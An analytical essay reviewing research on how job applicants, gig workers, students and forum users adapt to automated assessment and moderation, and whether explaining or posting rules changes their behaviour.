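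On 28 April 2022 the Chinese platform Weibo began, without announcement, to show every user's province or country, which allowed a test of who people were afraid of. Officials had justified the policy as a defense against misinformation and foreign interference. Yang and Xu (2025), in *User Location Disclosure Fails to Deter Overseas Criticism but Amplifies Regional Divisions*, recorded comments on 165 government and media accounts about every five minutes, and so captured many before censors could delete them. Overseas users did not withdraw, and their comments on international news briefly rose from 0.41 to 0.78 per post. But on posts about a particular Chinese province, comments from people in other provinces fell from 6.10 to 0.42.

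Yang and Xu doubt that fear of the state was the main reason comments fell. If it were, they argue, people should have been most cautious about their own province, where officials could most easily punish them. The initial falls don't support this argument, because comments from people in the province fell by 92 percent, from 1.85 to 0.15 per post, and comments from outsiders fell by 93 percent. The better evidence for their view is that local people soon returned while outsiders stayed away, and that insults about people's home provinces increased sharply in the replies.

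On platforms where users can report each other, fear of the audience and fear of the enforcer are hard to separate. The cosplayer who gave up livestreaming had reason to fear both, because hostile viewers could get her streams banned.

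## How applicants, workers and students adapt to what they think a machine rewards

A pole dancer who covers up for TikTok is trying to avoid a penalty, whereas a job applicant who copies phrases from the advertisement into her résumé is trying to get a higher score from the employer's software. Both act on folk models, but the applicant can form hers without having been rejected or hearing about other people's rejections. A general idea of what machines reward is enough, so she can start adapting before any software has scored her, and even if the employer doesn't use any.

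*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) describes a possible case, based on a survey of 1,421 job applicants who had played assessment games made by the company Equalture. The company had not said who or what was judging them. On a scale from 1 (only a human) to 7 (only an algorithm), the applicants' average guess was 4.69. Those who more strongly suspected an algorithm reported adjusting their behavior more. The company's software doesn't use AI, according to Rotterdam School of Management (2025), where Klesse works, though ordinary software may still have added up the scores. The link was weak, with a correlation of 0.12, so suspicion accounted for only about 1.4 percent of the variation in how much people said they had adapted.

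### The AI assessment effect

Across twelve studies with 13,342 participants, Goergen and colleagues found that people who expected an AI to assess them emphasized their analytical traits and played down intuition and emotion. The researchers call this the AI assessment effect.

In one experiment, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college. Half read that an AI would assess how they approached a task, and half that a person would. The instructions did not describe the task or the assessment criteria. On seven-point scales, the AI group described a more analytical approach (an average of 6.00, against 5.59) and a less intuitive one (4.20, against 4.82). Each gap was a little under half a standard deviation (Cohen's *d* of 0.44 and 0.43).

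The effect was smaller (*d* = 0.30) among 1,166 people recruited to represent the US population by age, gender and ethnicity. It was stronger among younger people, but knowing more about AI made no detectable difference. Goergen and colleagues also advertised a real event-planning job on the freelancing site Upwork, and the 278 applicants showed a similar effect (*d* = 0.25), although they were not assigned to an AI or human assessor strictly at random.

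People can easily claim to be logical, so a later study made 1,789 people choose between traits. To qualify for a research pool, they ranked four analytical and four intuitive attributes by how well each described them. The ranks of the four analytical attributes could total anywhere from 10 (all at the top) to 26 (all at the bottom). The median total was 16 for people who expected an algorithm to judge the ranking and 18 for those who expected a person, a difference equivalent to moving one analytical attribute up two places.

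Promising that a human would make the final decision reduced the effect but did not remove it. In another study, Goergen and colleagues found a median of 18 when an AI was the only assessor, 20 when a human was, and 19 when they said that an AI would judge the early stages and a human would make the final decision.

### Who would have been selected

Goergen and colleagues had 1,138 people describe themselves twice, at least four days apart. In the first round, the average score on the analytical scale was 5.42 for people who expected no assessment, 5.60 for those who expected a human assessor, and 5.85 for those who expected an AI. People therefore adjust for human assessors too, but less than for an AI.

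Participants who faced a different assessor each time averaged 6.00 when the AI assessed them and 5.52 when the human did. Goergen and colleagues calculated that if an employer accepted only people who scored above 6, 27 percent of participants would have been selected only under AI assessment.

The 27 percent figure was calculated from questionnaire answers, and no employer selected anyone. The cut-off of 6 was an example, but other cut-offs gave similar results. The figure overstates the assessor's influence, because people rarely answer the same questions identically twice, so some would have crossed the cut-off by chance. Some participants faced the same assessor both times, and the share of them who crossed it would show how much of the figure is due to chance.

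### Challenging the belief

Goergen and colleagues attribute the effect to a lay belief, or folk model, that AI gives more weight to analytical ability than to emotion and intuition. In the college experiment, participants rated the AI's emphasis on analytical attributes at 5.79 out of 7 and the human's at 4.19 (*d* = 1.23). Those who held the belief more strongly also described themselves as more analytical. But they reported both in the same questionnaire, so this result alone cannot show that one caused the other.

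Two further experiments therefore tried to change the belief. In one, with 2,321 people, some participants had to write down why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong before they ranked their attributes. Their median score was 20, where a lower score means they presented themselves as more analytical. People who expected a human had the same median, while people who expected an algorithm and did no writing had a median of 18. In the other experiment, with 2,370 people, some participants read that it was a "misjudgment" to think algorithms can't process emotions and intuition, and had to write down a reason why an algorithm might focus on them. They presented themselves as even less analytical (21) than people who expected a human (20).

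The belief probably does drive the effect, but the writing exercise may also have influenced people in other ways. In a pretest of the second version, the exercise brought people's beliefs about the algorithm down to about the level of their beliefs about a human assessor. If belief were all that mattered, their self-descriptions should have stopped at the human level too. Reading about emotion and intuition may have prompted some people to emphasize those traits directly. The exercise also put people off, with 196 dropping out of the writing group in the first experiment, compared with 27 and 28 in the other groups.

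### Announcing AI without saying what it values

The European Union, Illinois and New York City all have laws that require organizations to disclose their use of AI assessment. But an employer that announces only that it uses AI can distort its own results. Suppose two applicants would honestly rate themselves 5.4 and 5.7 for analytical thinking. The first believes that AI rewards analytical thinking and adds half a point, roughly the average shift from no assessment to AI assessment. The second doesn't believe this and answers honestly. The employer sees scores of 5.9 and 5.7 and ranks the applicants in the wrong order. The order would have been right if both had added half a point, so the ranking partly reflects the difference between their folk models.

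Good candidates may hide their intuition if they think an AI assessment won't reward it, even when the employer is looking for intuitive people. In *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates’ Behavior*, republished by the American Association for Physician Leadership, Goergen and colleagues advise employers to say what their AI evaluates and to give examples of successful candidates who showed intuition or creativity. This should reduce wrong guesses, although applicants who know the real criteria can tailor their answers to them.

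### What job seekers believe about résumé filters

A popular claim among job seekers is that applicant tracking systems (ATS), the software employers use to collect, sort and sometimes score applications, reject 75 percent of résumés before a human sees them. Career advisers spread milder versions. Oregon State University's *Why You Didn’t Hear Back* (2025) tells students that an employer's silence may be due to software, and that a résumé often goes through an ATS before a recruiter sees it, "if they ever do".

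*The 75% ATS Rejection Myth Shattered*, a press release from the résumé company Enhancv published by WBOC, traces the claim that applicant tracking systems (ATS) reject 75 percent of résumés to an unsourced sales pitch from 2012. Enhancv interviewed 25 US recruiters and found only two whose systems automatically rejected applicants because of their résumé's content. Automatic rejection for failing an eligibility requirement was more common. An applicant who gets such a rejection within minutes could easily blame the wording of the résumé.

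The 75 percent claim therefore has no known basis, but 25 interviews can't show that automatic rejection is rare. Williams (2025), in *Study reveals ATS rarely auto-rejects CVs, debunks 75% myth*, reports that the recruiters came from several industries and used more than ten systems between them. Even if they had been a random sample, two out of 25 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 1 to 26 percent. A share of recruiters also differs from a share of résumés, since one large employer may receive more applications than dozens of small ones.

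Estimates of how many employers screen by software vary. Goergen and colleagues cite a World Economic Forum figure that more than 90 percent of employers use automated systems to filter or rank applications. In a hiring survey of 1,725 people reported in *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026), 12.1 percent said an applicant tracking system was used for all screening tasks, 29.5 percent said it was used frequently, and 20.3 percent said it was not used at all.

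Many applicants also think they have to repeat the exact words of the advertisement. *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (2026), a study of 17 job seekers, quotes one who pasted job descriptions into a word-cloud generator to find the most frequent words. Another asked ChatGPT which keywords it would look for. Early systems searched for exact matches, but newer ones can recognize equivalent experience described in different words, as *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process* (2025) explains. Applicants can't tell which kind an employer uses, so it makes sense for them to use the advertisement's terms wherever those terms accurately describe them.

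Stuffing a résumé with keywords is riskier, because it can work on one screener and make the applicant look ridiculous to another. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) tested an irrelevant résumé filled with finance terms. The AI model Grok-fast rated it 92 out of 100, compared with 15 for an irrelevant résumé without the terms. The terms did not change the ratings from ChatGPT-fast and Gemini-fast, and ChatGPT-fast described the stuffed résumé as a satirical or incoherent imitation of finance experience.

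Employers may not gain much from keywords either. At an insurer studied in *Decision Traces* (2026), 70 percent of 3,597 résumé keywords were associated with worse sales, and agents with longer keyword lists sold slightly less (a correlation of −0.09). *Decision Traces* suggests that some agents had padded their résumés to get past filters. But the insurer had sales figures only for people it hired. If long keyword lists helped weak candidates get hired, agents with longer lists could sell less even if list length and sales ability were unrelated among all applicants.

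Enhancv's press release addresses three other beliefs. It says that modern systems can read PDFs, columns and graphics, though Enhancv is in the résumé business and has a commercial interest in that conclusion. It also reports that 56 percent of the recruiters (14 of the 25) disregarded automated match scores; the other 11 may have used them. Finally, 52 percent said that applying within the first two or three days improved a candidate's chances because recruiters might otherwise have finished their shortlists, so any advantage from applying early has little to do with filters.

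### Freelancers under a concealed rating

Applicants often hear nothing back, but freelancers on a work platform can watch their scores change. In *The Invisible Cage*, Rahman (2021) studied freelancers on a platform that had replaced a fairly transparent rating with a hidden one. Nearly all of them had gamed the old system to reach almost five stars, so the platform could not tell them apart. Under the new system, a score could rise, fall or stay the same after a project for no visible reason (Rahman, *opaque algorithms are creating an invisible cage for platform workers*, Marxist Sociology Blog, 2021). Even the most successful freelancers could not work out the formula. Those who thought they had worked it out found it hard to confirm, because the algorithm had changed or seemed to treat other people differently.

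Some freelancers experimented with ways to raise their scores, while others played it safe by limiting what they did on the platform. Their choice depended largely on how much they relied on the platform for income and whether their score had fallen. According to *How We Respond To Being Judged By Algorithms At Work*, highly rated freelancers who relied on the platform tended to experiment if their score had fallen and to play it safe if it hadn't. Both responses are sensible, because a freelancer whose score has held up has reason to think that something she does is working and that an experiment might spoil it, but she has less reason to carry on as before after an unexplained fall.

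Some freelancers who relied on the platform and had lost points tried to persuade clients to work with them elsewhere, although this could get their accounts suspended. Those who relied on it less looked for other sources of work. The platform earned nothing from jobs that moved elsewhere, so concealing the formula also cost it revenue.

Workers may also give up paid work to protect a rating. Kellogg Insight's *How Gig Workers Push Back Against Their “Digital Boss”* (2022) reports that Rahman and Lindsey Cameron found freelancers who abandoned projects without pay because they expected a low rating. One ride-hailing driver never started a trip with a passenger who had a bad attitude, because "that means bad ratings".

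### Couriers and drivers

Food couriers in China have to consider how their movements look on a customer's phone. Meng, Shi and colleagues interviewed 17 couriers and 23 customers for *When Data Becomes Judgment* (2026). Customers follow the courier on a live map, and their complaints can lead to fines. One courier avoided some shortcuts, despite knowing they were faster, because the courier would lose phone signal there and vanish from the map. Another would "move a bit" during long waits, because standing still attracted complaints. A third sometimes prioritized the order that looked most likely to alarm a customer, even if it was farther away.

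These couriers have a folk model of what customers infer from the map, and the customer interviews support it. One customer who saw "just one dot sitting there without moving" felt the courier was deliberately stalling. If couriers take slower routes to look busy, everyone loses time, but Meng and colleagues did not measure how much. Some couriers they interviewed did not change their behavior.

Ride-hailing drivers who depend on the income may not dare to test a warning. In *Beyond Riding* (2025), participants discussed notifications that discouraged drivers from using a "last ride" feature except at the end of a shift. One said that after such a warning, people trying to feed their families would not risk their "only source of income".

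Drivers can learn even less from deactivation than from a falling score. *FareShare* (2025) notes that Uber and Lyft lack clear thresholds for the violations that lead to deactivation. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026), a study of gig workers in India, describes one-line notices that cited a "policy violation" and gave no evidence. A driver who gets such a notice can't experiment to find the cause, because the account no longer works.

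### Students and AI-text detectors

Students who fear that a detector will mistake their own writing for AI writing have a reason to change how they write, for example by using plainer words or leaving in small errors. It is unclear how many do so. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) tested whether writers would try to sound more "human" if warned that software would scan their text for AI. Warned and unwarned writers did not differ on any feature of behavior or style it tested. But these writers had a chatbot available and did not risk a misconduct charge, so the result is weak evidence about honest students with a degree at stake.

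Such a student has some reason to worry about sounding too polished. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested the commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero and found that, outside science and engineering, long words and academic vocabulary were associated with higher AI scores. This suggests that plainer words might help, but the effect depends on the detector. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) compared 135,389 manuscripts by non-native English writers with professionally edited versions. The same edits raised AI scores on some of the 13 detectors tested and lowered them on others.

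The share of human writing that these detectors wrongly flagged ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Changing her style would not help a student whose teacher uses a detector at either extreme. For detectors in between, she would have to know which one her teacher uses and how it responds to style. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) warns that detectors can disagree about the same essay, and recommends keystroke logs or recordings of the writing session as further evidence. A student would probably protect herself better by keeping her drafts than by deliberately writing worse.

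Students who cheat have a more effective way to adapt. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, a tool that rewrites AI text to sound human cut the detection rate to below 4 percent. An honest student can therefore make her work worse and gain little protection, while her teacher still misses much of the cheating.

### When adapting does harm

Adapting harms people when they are wrong about what the assessor rewards, or when the drawbacks outweigh the benefits to them. It harms the assessor when people improve their scores without improving what the assessor cares about. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) reports a November 2024 experiment that shows how to measure both harms. The researchers paid 208 online workers to write captions for 20 pictures, and told about half that ChatGPT would grade the captions and the rest that a graduate student would.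 Both groups knew that captions should be interesting, effortful and accurate, and that the top 30 percent for each picture would earn a $1 bonus.

Workers who expected ChatGPT to grade their captions wrote longer ones than workers who expected human graders (251 characters on average, against 229) and spent less time on them (85 seconds, against 94). They also pasted text into 20.1 percent of their captions, against 10.4 percent in the other group. Almog and colleagues then had both ChatGPT and graduate students grade every caption out of 9. ChatGPT gave an average of 6.05 to the captions written for it and 6.32 to those written for humans.

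The change in behavior therefore lowered workers' scores by an average of 0.27 points. ChatGPT gave about half a point for every 100 extra characters, so the additional 22 characters raised the average by about 0.11 points, while the other differences between the captions lowered it by about 0.38. A worker who wrote for ChatGPT as carefully as others wrote for humans would probably have won more bonuses. The group as a whole lost no money, because 30 percent of its captions won a bonus regardless, and its members saved nine seconds per caption.

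The graduate students slightly preferred the captions written for ChatGPT (5.07, against 4.97 for those written for humans) because more of them contained pasted text, which the students liked. Among captions of equal length, the students preferred those written for humans. An employer that only wanted detailed captions might have been satisfied, but one paying for people's own writing would have received about twice as many captions with pasted text.

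Some workers may have made less effort because a high score from ChatGPT pleased them less, not because they misjudged what it would reward. Workers in the ChatGPT group rated their pleasure at a high score 4.09 on a five-point scale, against 4.41 in the group scored by a human. If so, employers could not fix the problem by disclosing their criteria, which both groups in this experiment already knew.

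## Whether explaining a penalty changes what people do next

The caption writers in that experiment knew what the graders wanted before they began. People subject to an automated enforcer often learn its rule later, if at all, from an explanation. An explanation here means a reason given to a person for a particular decision after it is made. Operators hope that someone who understands a penalty won't incur it again, but people can also avoid a second penalty without understanding the first.

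### Four effects an explanation can have

Suppose a forum bans advertising. A potter posts a photo of a bowl with a link to her shop, and the forum's filter removes the post. She assumes that the forum doesn't allow photos. Then the forum tells her that the link was the problem.

The explanation may correct her folk model, so she goes back to posting photos without the link. It may make the rule seem fair, so she takes more care with the forum's other rules too. It may remind her that the forum is monitored, which could make her cautious for a while, whatever the stated reason. Or it may teach her how to avoid getting caught, so she puts the shop's address inside the next picture, where the filter can't read it.

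In all four cases the filter removes fewer of her posts, so a researcher who counts only removals can't tell the cases apart. To detect evasion, the researcher would need people who know the rules to read the posts the filter let through. If removals fell but these readers found as much advertising as before, users had learned to get around the filter.

Other comparisons would distinguish the remaining effects. If an explanation works by correcting people's folk models, it should change only the conduct it covers, and only among people who had misunderstood the rule. If it works by making the penalty seem fair, people should also comply better with rules it didn't mention. If people are merely reacting to being watched, those told only that the forum removed their post should improve as much as those also given a reason, and their caution should fade if no more penalties follow.

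A good experiment would therefore notify every user whose post was removed, tell a random half of them why, ask both halves what they think the rule is, and have human readers grade their later posts. None of the studies below did all of this.

### Early evidence from Reddit

Reddit suited this research because its communities, called subreddits, handle removals differently. Volunteers moderate each one, often with bots. When Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019) wrote *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Reddit did not automatically tell users that a moderator had removed their post, and most subreddits chose not to tell them either. Users could still see the post on their own profile, so they might learn of the removal only when they couldn't find the post on the subreddit's front page.

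In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) analyzed a sample of 32 million Reddit posts and found that users who received explanations had lower odds of future removals. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots. In *Transparency in moderation really matters*, a discussion of the paper among people who run online forums, one moderator preferred to deal with users privately because a public notice can humiliate someone who made an honest mistake.

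These results came from regression models, which cannot establish that the explanations caused the improvement. Subreddits that explain removals may also have clearer rules, and moderators may save their explanations for users who seem sincere. Jhaver, Rathi and Saha (2023) also note in *Bystanders of Online Moderation* that the users who received explanations went on to post less. Some of the drop in removals may therefore have come from fewer posts rather than better ones.

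Jhaver, Appling and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after their content was removed. Only 18 percent accepted that the removal was appropriate, 37 percent did not understand why it had happened, and 29 percent expressed frustration. Some of those who had received no notice made up folk theories of how moderation worked, which reinforced their resentment. Many users therefore had misunderstandings that an explanation might have corrected.

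People who had received an explanation were more likely to think the removal was fair and to say they would post again. This seems to conflict with the finding that users given explanations posted less, but the survey recorded only intentions, which people may not have acted on. Those who already thought the removal was fair may also have paid more attention to the explanation. The researchers did not judge whether the removals were correct, so a persuasive reason for a wrongful removal would have counted as a success.

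### What slow moderators revealed

On the subreddit ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Its moderators removed 22,788 comments by hand between January 2015 and March 2018. They usually replied with the reason and instructions for appealing, and a third removal within six months triggered a temporary ban.

In *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy*, Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2019) examined whether removing users' content improved their behavior. Across 2,752 cases, users broke the rules increasingly often before the removal and less often afterward. But someone who breaks a rule at the height of an argument may calm down even without a removal.

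To separate the effect of a removal from changes that would have happened anyway, the researchers used delays in moderation. In about 40 percent of cases, removal took more than two hours, and some commenters kept posting in the meantime. Suppose moderators removed Ann's comment after three hours and Ben's after four, and both commented again shortly before and shortly after the three-hour mark. By the later comment, only Ann had experienced a removal, so Ben's behavior shows how much people change in that time without one. If rule-breaking fell from 10 to 6 percent of comments among people like Ann, and from 10 to 9 percent among people like Ben, the removal would account for three points of the four-point drop in Ann's group.

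Srinivasan and colleagues call this design delayed feedback. They applied it to 775 removed comments whose authors were also commenting in other discussions, and to 1,139 whose authors kept commenting in the same discussion. In both samples, removal reduced rule-breaking in the author's next comment. It had no detectable effect on swearing.

This is stronger causal evidence than the Reddit regressions, as long as moderators didn't reach the worst comments first. But it covers only one later comment per user, and only users active enough to post before and after the removal. Users were also somewhat more likely to leave ChangeMyView after a removal than after other comments, and there is no data on what those who left did next.

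The design also cannot separate the effect of the explanation from the effects of the removal and the threat of a ban, because users received all three together. If users had become more committed to the community's standards in general, they would probably have sworn less too. The narrower change seems more likely to reflect a corrected folk model or simple caution, though one comment is weak evidence.

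### Deleted and hidden comments on Facebook

Facebook's automated moderation allows a cleaner comparison. A classifier scores comments from 0 to 1 on how likely they are to break the policy on violence and incitement. If the score passes one threshold, Facebook hides the comment unless a viewer chooses to see all comments. If it passes a higher one, Facebook deletes the comment and warns its author.

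*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) compares what people did after posting comments that scored just above or just below each threshold. Such comments are nearly alike, so if the people who wrote them behave differently afterward, the penalty is probably the reason. The data covered 412 million comments that American adults posted from June to August 2022.

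User reports and other systems also affect what Facebook deletes, so passing the threshold makes deletion more likely but not certain. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues therefore used a fuzzy regression discontinuity, which divides the jump in later behavior at the threshold by the jump in the chance of deletion. For example, if passing the threshold raised the chance of deletion by 50 percentage points and reduced later violations by 0.06 per person, the estimated effect of a deletion would be 0.06 / 0.5 = 0.12 fewer violations.

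Deleting a first-time offender's comment reduced the number of their comments that Facebook hid or deleted over the next week by 0.117 per person, about half the average of 0.23 for authors just below the threshold. But these offenders also posted about 4.6 fewer comments, compared with an average of 13, so they had fewer chances to offend. By these figures, the rate of penalized comments fell only from about 1.8 to 1.3 per hundred.

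Over 28 days, deletion reduced penalized comments by 0.192 per person, while the estimated drop in commenting had shrunk to two comments and was no longer statistically significant. People seem to have resumed commenting while still offending less, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a lasting drop in commenting.

Hiding a comment had no significant effect on the commenter's later behavior. Facebook warned people only when it deleted their comments, but the warning may not explain why deletion had a different effect. Deletion is also a harsher penalty and applies to comments with higher scores, and repeat offenders lost the ability to post for a day. Even if the warning did change behavior, it may have done so by reminding people that Facebook was watching, without correcting anyone's idea of the rule.

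Horta Ribeiro and colleagues counted only the violations that Facebook caught, so a user who had learned to evade detection by rewording threats would also appear to have reformed.

In threads with 20 or fewer earlier comments, deleting one comment also led to 0.876 fewer penalized comments by other people. Those people saw no sign that Facebook had deleted anything, so they can't have learned a rule from the deletion. More likely, the deletion removed a comment that would have provoked them.

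### Comparing kinds of explanation

Zhou and colleagues compared different kinds of explanation, using the 11.8 million Reddit moderation events from which they calculated the self-censorship scores discussed earlier. The events involved 9.3 million users and 61,261 subreddits. The study has no comparison group of users who received no explanation, so it can't show whether explaining a removal is better than not explaining it.

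Besides self-censorship, they gave users a score for resistance, based on how often moderators acted against them again. They then defined compliance as the absence of both:

compliance = (1 − self-censorship) × (1 − resistance)

Compliance was highest after moderation by bots. On average, it was 0.045 lower when an individual moderator acted and 0.078 lower when the message came from a shared team account. Team accounts were also associated with the most withdrawal. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a team account makes an appeal seem impossible, but they had only posting records, so they could not check what users thought.

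The kind of violation mattered as well. Average compliance was 0.878 after formatting violations and 0.765 after harmful or illegal content.

Zhou and colleagues also used text-analysis software to measure the wording of the explanations. Longer explanations were associated with more resistance, and the association was almost five times as strong for harmful or illegal content as for account problems, such as a too-new account (a slope of 0.90, against 0.19). Addressing the user directly and positively was associated with less withdrawal but more resistance, again especially for harmful content (0.71, against 0.31). Explanations that spelled out their logic were associated with less resistance after formatting violations but more after account problems. The researchers ran 480 tests of whether the effect of wording depended on the situation, and 33 remained significant after they corrected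 for the number of tests.

On this evidence, a long or personal explanation could backfire when the violation is serious. Zhou and colleagues think an elaborate justification makes the penalty feel more severe and so provokes people. But moderators probably write more when a user has argued with them or broken the rules before, and such a user is more likely to get into trouble again however long the message is.

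### Why the bots' advantage may be misleading

Bots and people dealt with different violations. Harmful or illegal content accounted for 0.5 percent of the bots' explanations, 3.8 percent of the individual moderators' and 7 percent of the team accounts'. Many of the users whom bots penalized for account problems could also comply by waiting for their accounts to get older, without learning anything.

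Comparing bots and people within each type of violation doesn't fully solve this, because the types are broad. "Harmful or illegal content", for instance, includes both malicious posts and copyright infringement.

Zhou and colleagues classified a moderator as a bot if its username contained "bot" or "auto". This rule would count a person called Abbott as a bot, and a bot with an ordinary name as a person. Random mistakes of this kind would tend to make bots and people look more alike, so they are less worrying than the difference in cases.

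A bigger problem is that the compliance score barely falls when users repeat violations. The resistance score stays near zero until moderators act against about half of a user's posts. Under the study's formula, a user who posted as much as before and faced no further moderation would score about 0.94 for compliance. If moderators acted against three in ten of the user's later posts, the score would still be about 0.92.

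The score also cannot distinguish learning from evasion. The potter who moved her shop's address into a picture would score the same as one who had stopped advertising. The study therefore gives moderators little reason to shorten their explanations or hand them over to bots. It does suggest useful experiments, such as randomly sending short or long explanations for the same violation.

### Filtering that nobody explained

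Some enforcement comes with no explanation. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomized trials, each with 100,000 users, on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbors. In the first, in 2022, Nextdoor filtered offensive comments only after somebody reported them, and views of such comments fell by 12 percent. In the second, in 2023 and 2024, software scored posts and comments almost as soon as people wrote them, and views of offensive posts fell by 95 percent. Neither filter significantly changed how often members visited, how much they read or what they posted, including how much offensive content they wrote.

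The Nextdoor trials tested whether people behave differently when they see less offensive content. Nextdoor randomly assigned members to a test group that saw a filtered site or a control group that saw everything. An author's offensive post could be hidden from some neighbors and visible to others, whichever group the author was in, so the trials did not test whether people learn anything from a penalty they don't know about.

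Nextdoor did not tell any authors that it had filtered their posts or comments, so the trials offer no comparison of explained and unexplained filtering either. Viewers in the first trial's test group did get a hint of the filtering from a switch for showing all comments, which they used less than 1 percent of the time.

Grüning and Katsaros contrast their results with Facebook's deletions and argue that what users are told matters as much as the penalty. They may be right, but the platforms and penalties differ, and the comparison is between people who wrote offensive content and people who mostly read the site.

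The trials are also less informative about offensive posting than their size suggests. In the second trial, control group members viewed an average of 148 posts after the trial began, of which 0.085 were offensive, or about one in 1,700, so even a 95 percent reduction hardly changed what a typical member saw. Grüning and Katsaros separately examined members who had seen offensive content before the trial and found no change in what those members posted either.

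Offensive comments were also rare, at about 0.002 per member. Grüning and Katsaros report that their analysis could reliably detect effects as small as 0.02 standard deviations. For offensive comments, that is roughly 0.001 per member, or half the average. So the filter could have reduced such comments by a third without the trial reliably detecting it.

### People who see others' removals explained

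On Reddit, moderators often post the reason for a removal as a public comment, so other users may learn from it too. Jhaver, Rathi and Saha studied these bystanders on two large subreddits, AskReddit and science. They found 636 explanations from June 2022 and counted everyone who had commented in those discussions as a bystander, except the users whose posts had been removed. They compared 9,732 bystanders with users who had behaved similarly before June but had not commented in any discussion with an explanation.

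Over the following six months, bystanders posted more than the comparison group on both subreddits. The share of comments in what they posted also rose by about 20 percentage points relative to the comparison group. But moderators removed the same share of their submissions (posts that start a discussion) as before, so there was no sign that bystanders followed the rules any better.

Jhaver and colleagues suggest each bystander may have learned one rule and kept breaking others. They also suggest bystanders may have concluded that moderators police submissions more strictly than comments, and switched to commenting to be safe. This belief about moderators would be a folk model based on other people's penalties. The study counted only removed submissions, so it would have missed any violations that moved into comments.

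The increase in posting may be due to how the groups were chosen. Bystanders qualified by commenting in a discussion that received an explanation in June, so nearly all of them were probably still active around then. Members of the comparison group needed only to have posted in the previous six months, and some may already have lost interest in the subreddit. In that case, bystanders would have posted more than the comparison group afterward even if none had read an explanation.

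Some people in the study probably hadn't read the explanation, because the study included people who commented before it appeared and may never have returned to the discussion. Until researchers can observe who reads these explanations, the case for making them public is weak, and a forum moderator's worry about humiliating people deserves some weight.

### When an explanation seems to work

An explanation seems most likely to help people who broke a rule by mistake, want to stay, and can tell what to do differently. Formatting violations are a good example, because a user who learns that titles need a tag can add one. Someone who meant to threaten another user already knows what was wrong with the comment. The Reddit results for different violations are consistent with this pattern but don't prove it.

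The reason apparently need not come from a person. Neither large Reddit study found that human moderators' explanations led to fewer later violations than bots' explanations did. This is useful to operators of automated enforcers, who can attach a reason to every decision with far less work than moderators need to write one. Timing may also matter. Jhaver and colleagues cite research in which users who were educated about a platform's rules within a week of a removal were less likely to post violating content again.

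An explanation can correct a folk model only if it describes the rule that was actually applied. A moderator who removes a post usually knows why, but an automated notice may cite the published rule that the filter is supposed to enforce. If the filter reacted to a single word and the notice cites a rule against harassment, the author may soften the tone but keep the word, and have the next post removed too. None of these studies checked whether the explanations were accurate.

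An accurate explanation can also reduce penalties by discouraging people from posting things the rules allow. Suppose a filter misclassifies a medical photo as pornography, and the platform tells the woman who posted it exactly what the filter detected. If she stops posting such photos to avoid another penalty, a study that counts repeat removals would record an improvement, even though she broke no rule. The explanation would help her only if she could use it to get the photo restored.

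## Whether publishing rules, odds and scores in advance changes behavior

An explanation can only help people who have already been penalized. Operators can also use advance disclosure, telling people the rules, the odds of detection or their own scores before they act. Advance disclosure is easier to test than explanation because researchers can randomly choose who receives it.

### Posting the rules

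In 2016 Reddit's science forum, r/science, had 13.5 million subscribers and about 1,200 volunteer moderators, who were removing roughly half of all newcomers' comments. *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2016) describes a 29-day experiment that Matias ran with the moderators and published in a scientific journal in 2019. A bot pinned a message to the top of randomly chosen discussions, warning that moderators would remove jokes, memes, abuse, off-topic remarks and medical advice, and stating how many moderators there were. To avoid judging comments in those discussions differently, the moderators changed their own view of the forum so that they could not tell which discussions had the message.

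The experiment covered 2,190 discussions with 18,264 comments by newcomers. Without the message, a newcomer's comment had a 52.5 percent chance of following the rules, according to Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*. The message raised that chance by about 8 percentage points and increased the number of newcomers' comments by 70 percent on average.

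These two effects change the moderators' workload in opposite directions. Suppose newcomers would have written 100 comments without the message, 47 of which broke the rules. With the message, they would write 170, about 66 of which would break the rules. The forum would gain about 50 acceptable comments, but its moderators would have 40 percent more to remove. Matias acknowledges that total removals may have risen.

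He also acknowledges that he could not tell whether the message changed how people behaved or who chose to comment. In the example, the original 100 comments could have followed the rules at the same rate as before. If about 73 percent of the 70 additional comments followed the rules, the overall rate would still rise by 8 points. The message would then have attracted better-behaved people without changing anyone's behavior.

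The effect of posting rules may depend on the wording or the setting. In a preliminary analysis, Matias (2016) found that posting rules reduced newcomers' comments by about 65 percent in question-and-answer sessions with scientists. There were only 24 such sessions, and the message posted in them was different and longer, with instructions for students and academics on displaying their credentials. Newcomers may have concluded that the forum was not for them, or the message may have pushed the discussion down the page.

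### Checking a draft against the rules

The r/science message listed the published rules, but human moderators still decided what broke them. A later Reddit feature, Post Guidance, comes closer to disclosing the rule an automated enforcer applies. Moderators write simple text rules, such as requiring every title to end with a question mark, and the software checks each post as the author writes it. If the draft breaks a rule, the author sees a message and may be unable to submit the post until they fix it.

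*Post Guidance for Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that followed each of 97,616 users in 33 subreddits for 28 days. Half of the users had the Post Guidance feature. They submitted 13 percent fewer posts than the other group, but 53 percent of their posts stayed up, compared with 43 percent. As a result, they had 5.8 percent more surviving posts, with an uncertainty range of 0.6 to 11.2 percent. Removals by AutoModerator, the bot that enforces many subreddits' rules, fell by 35 percent.

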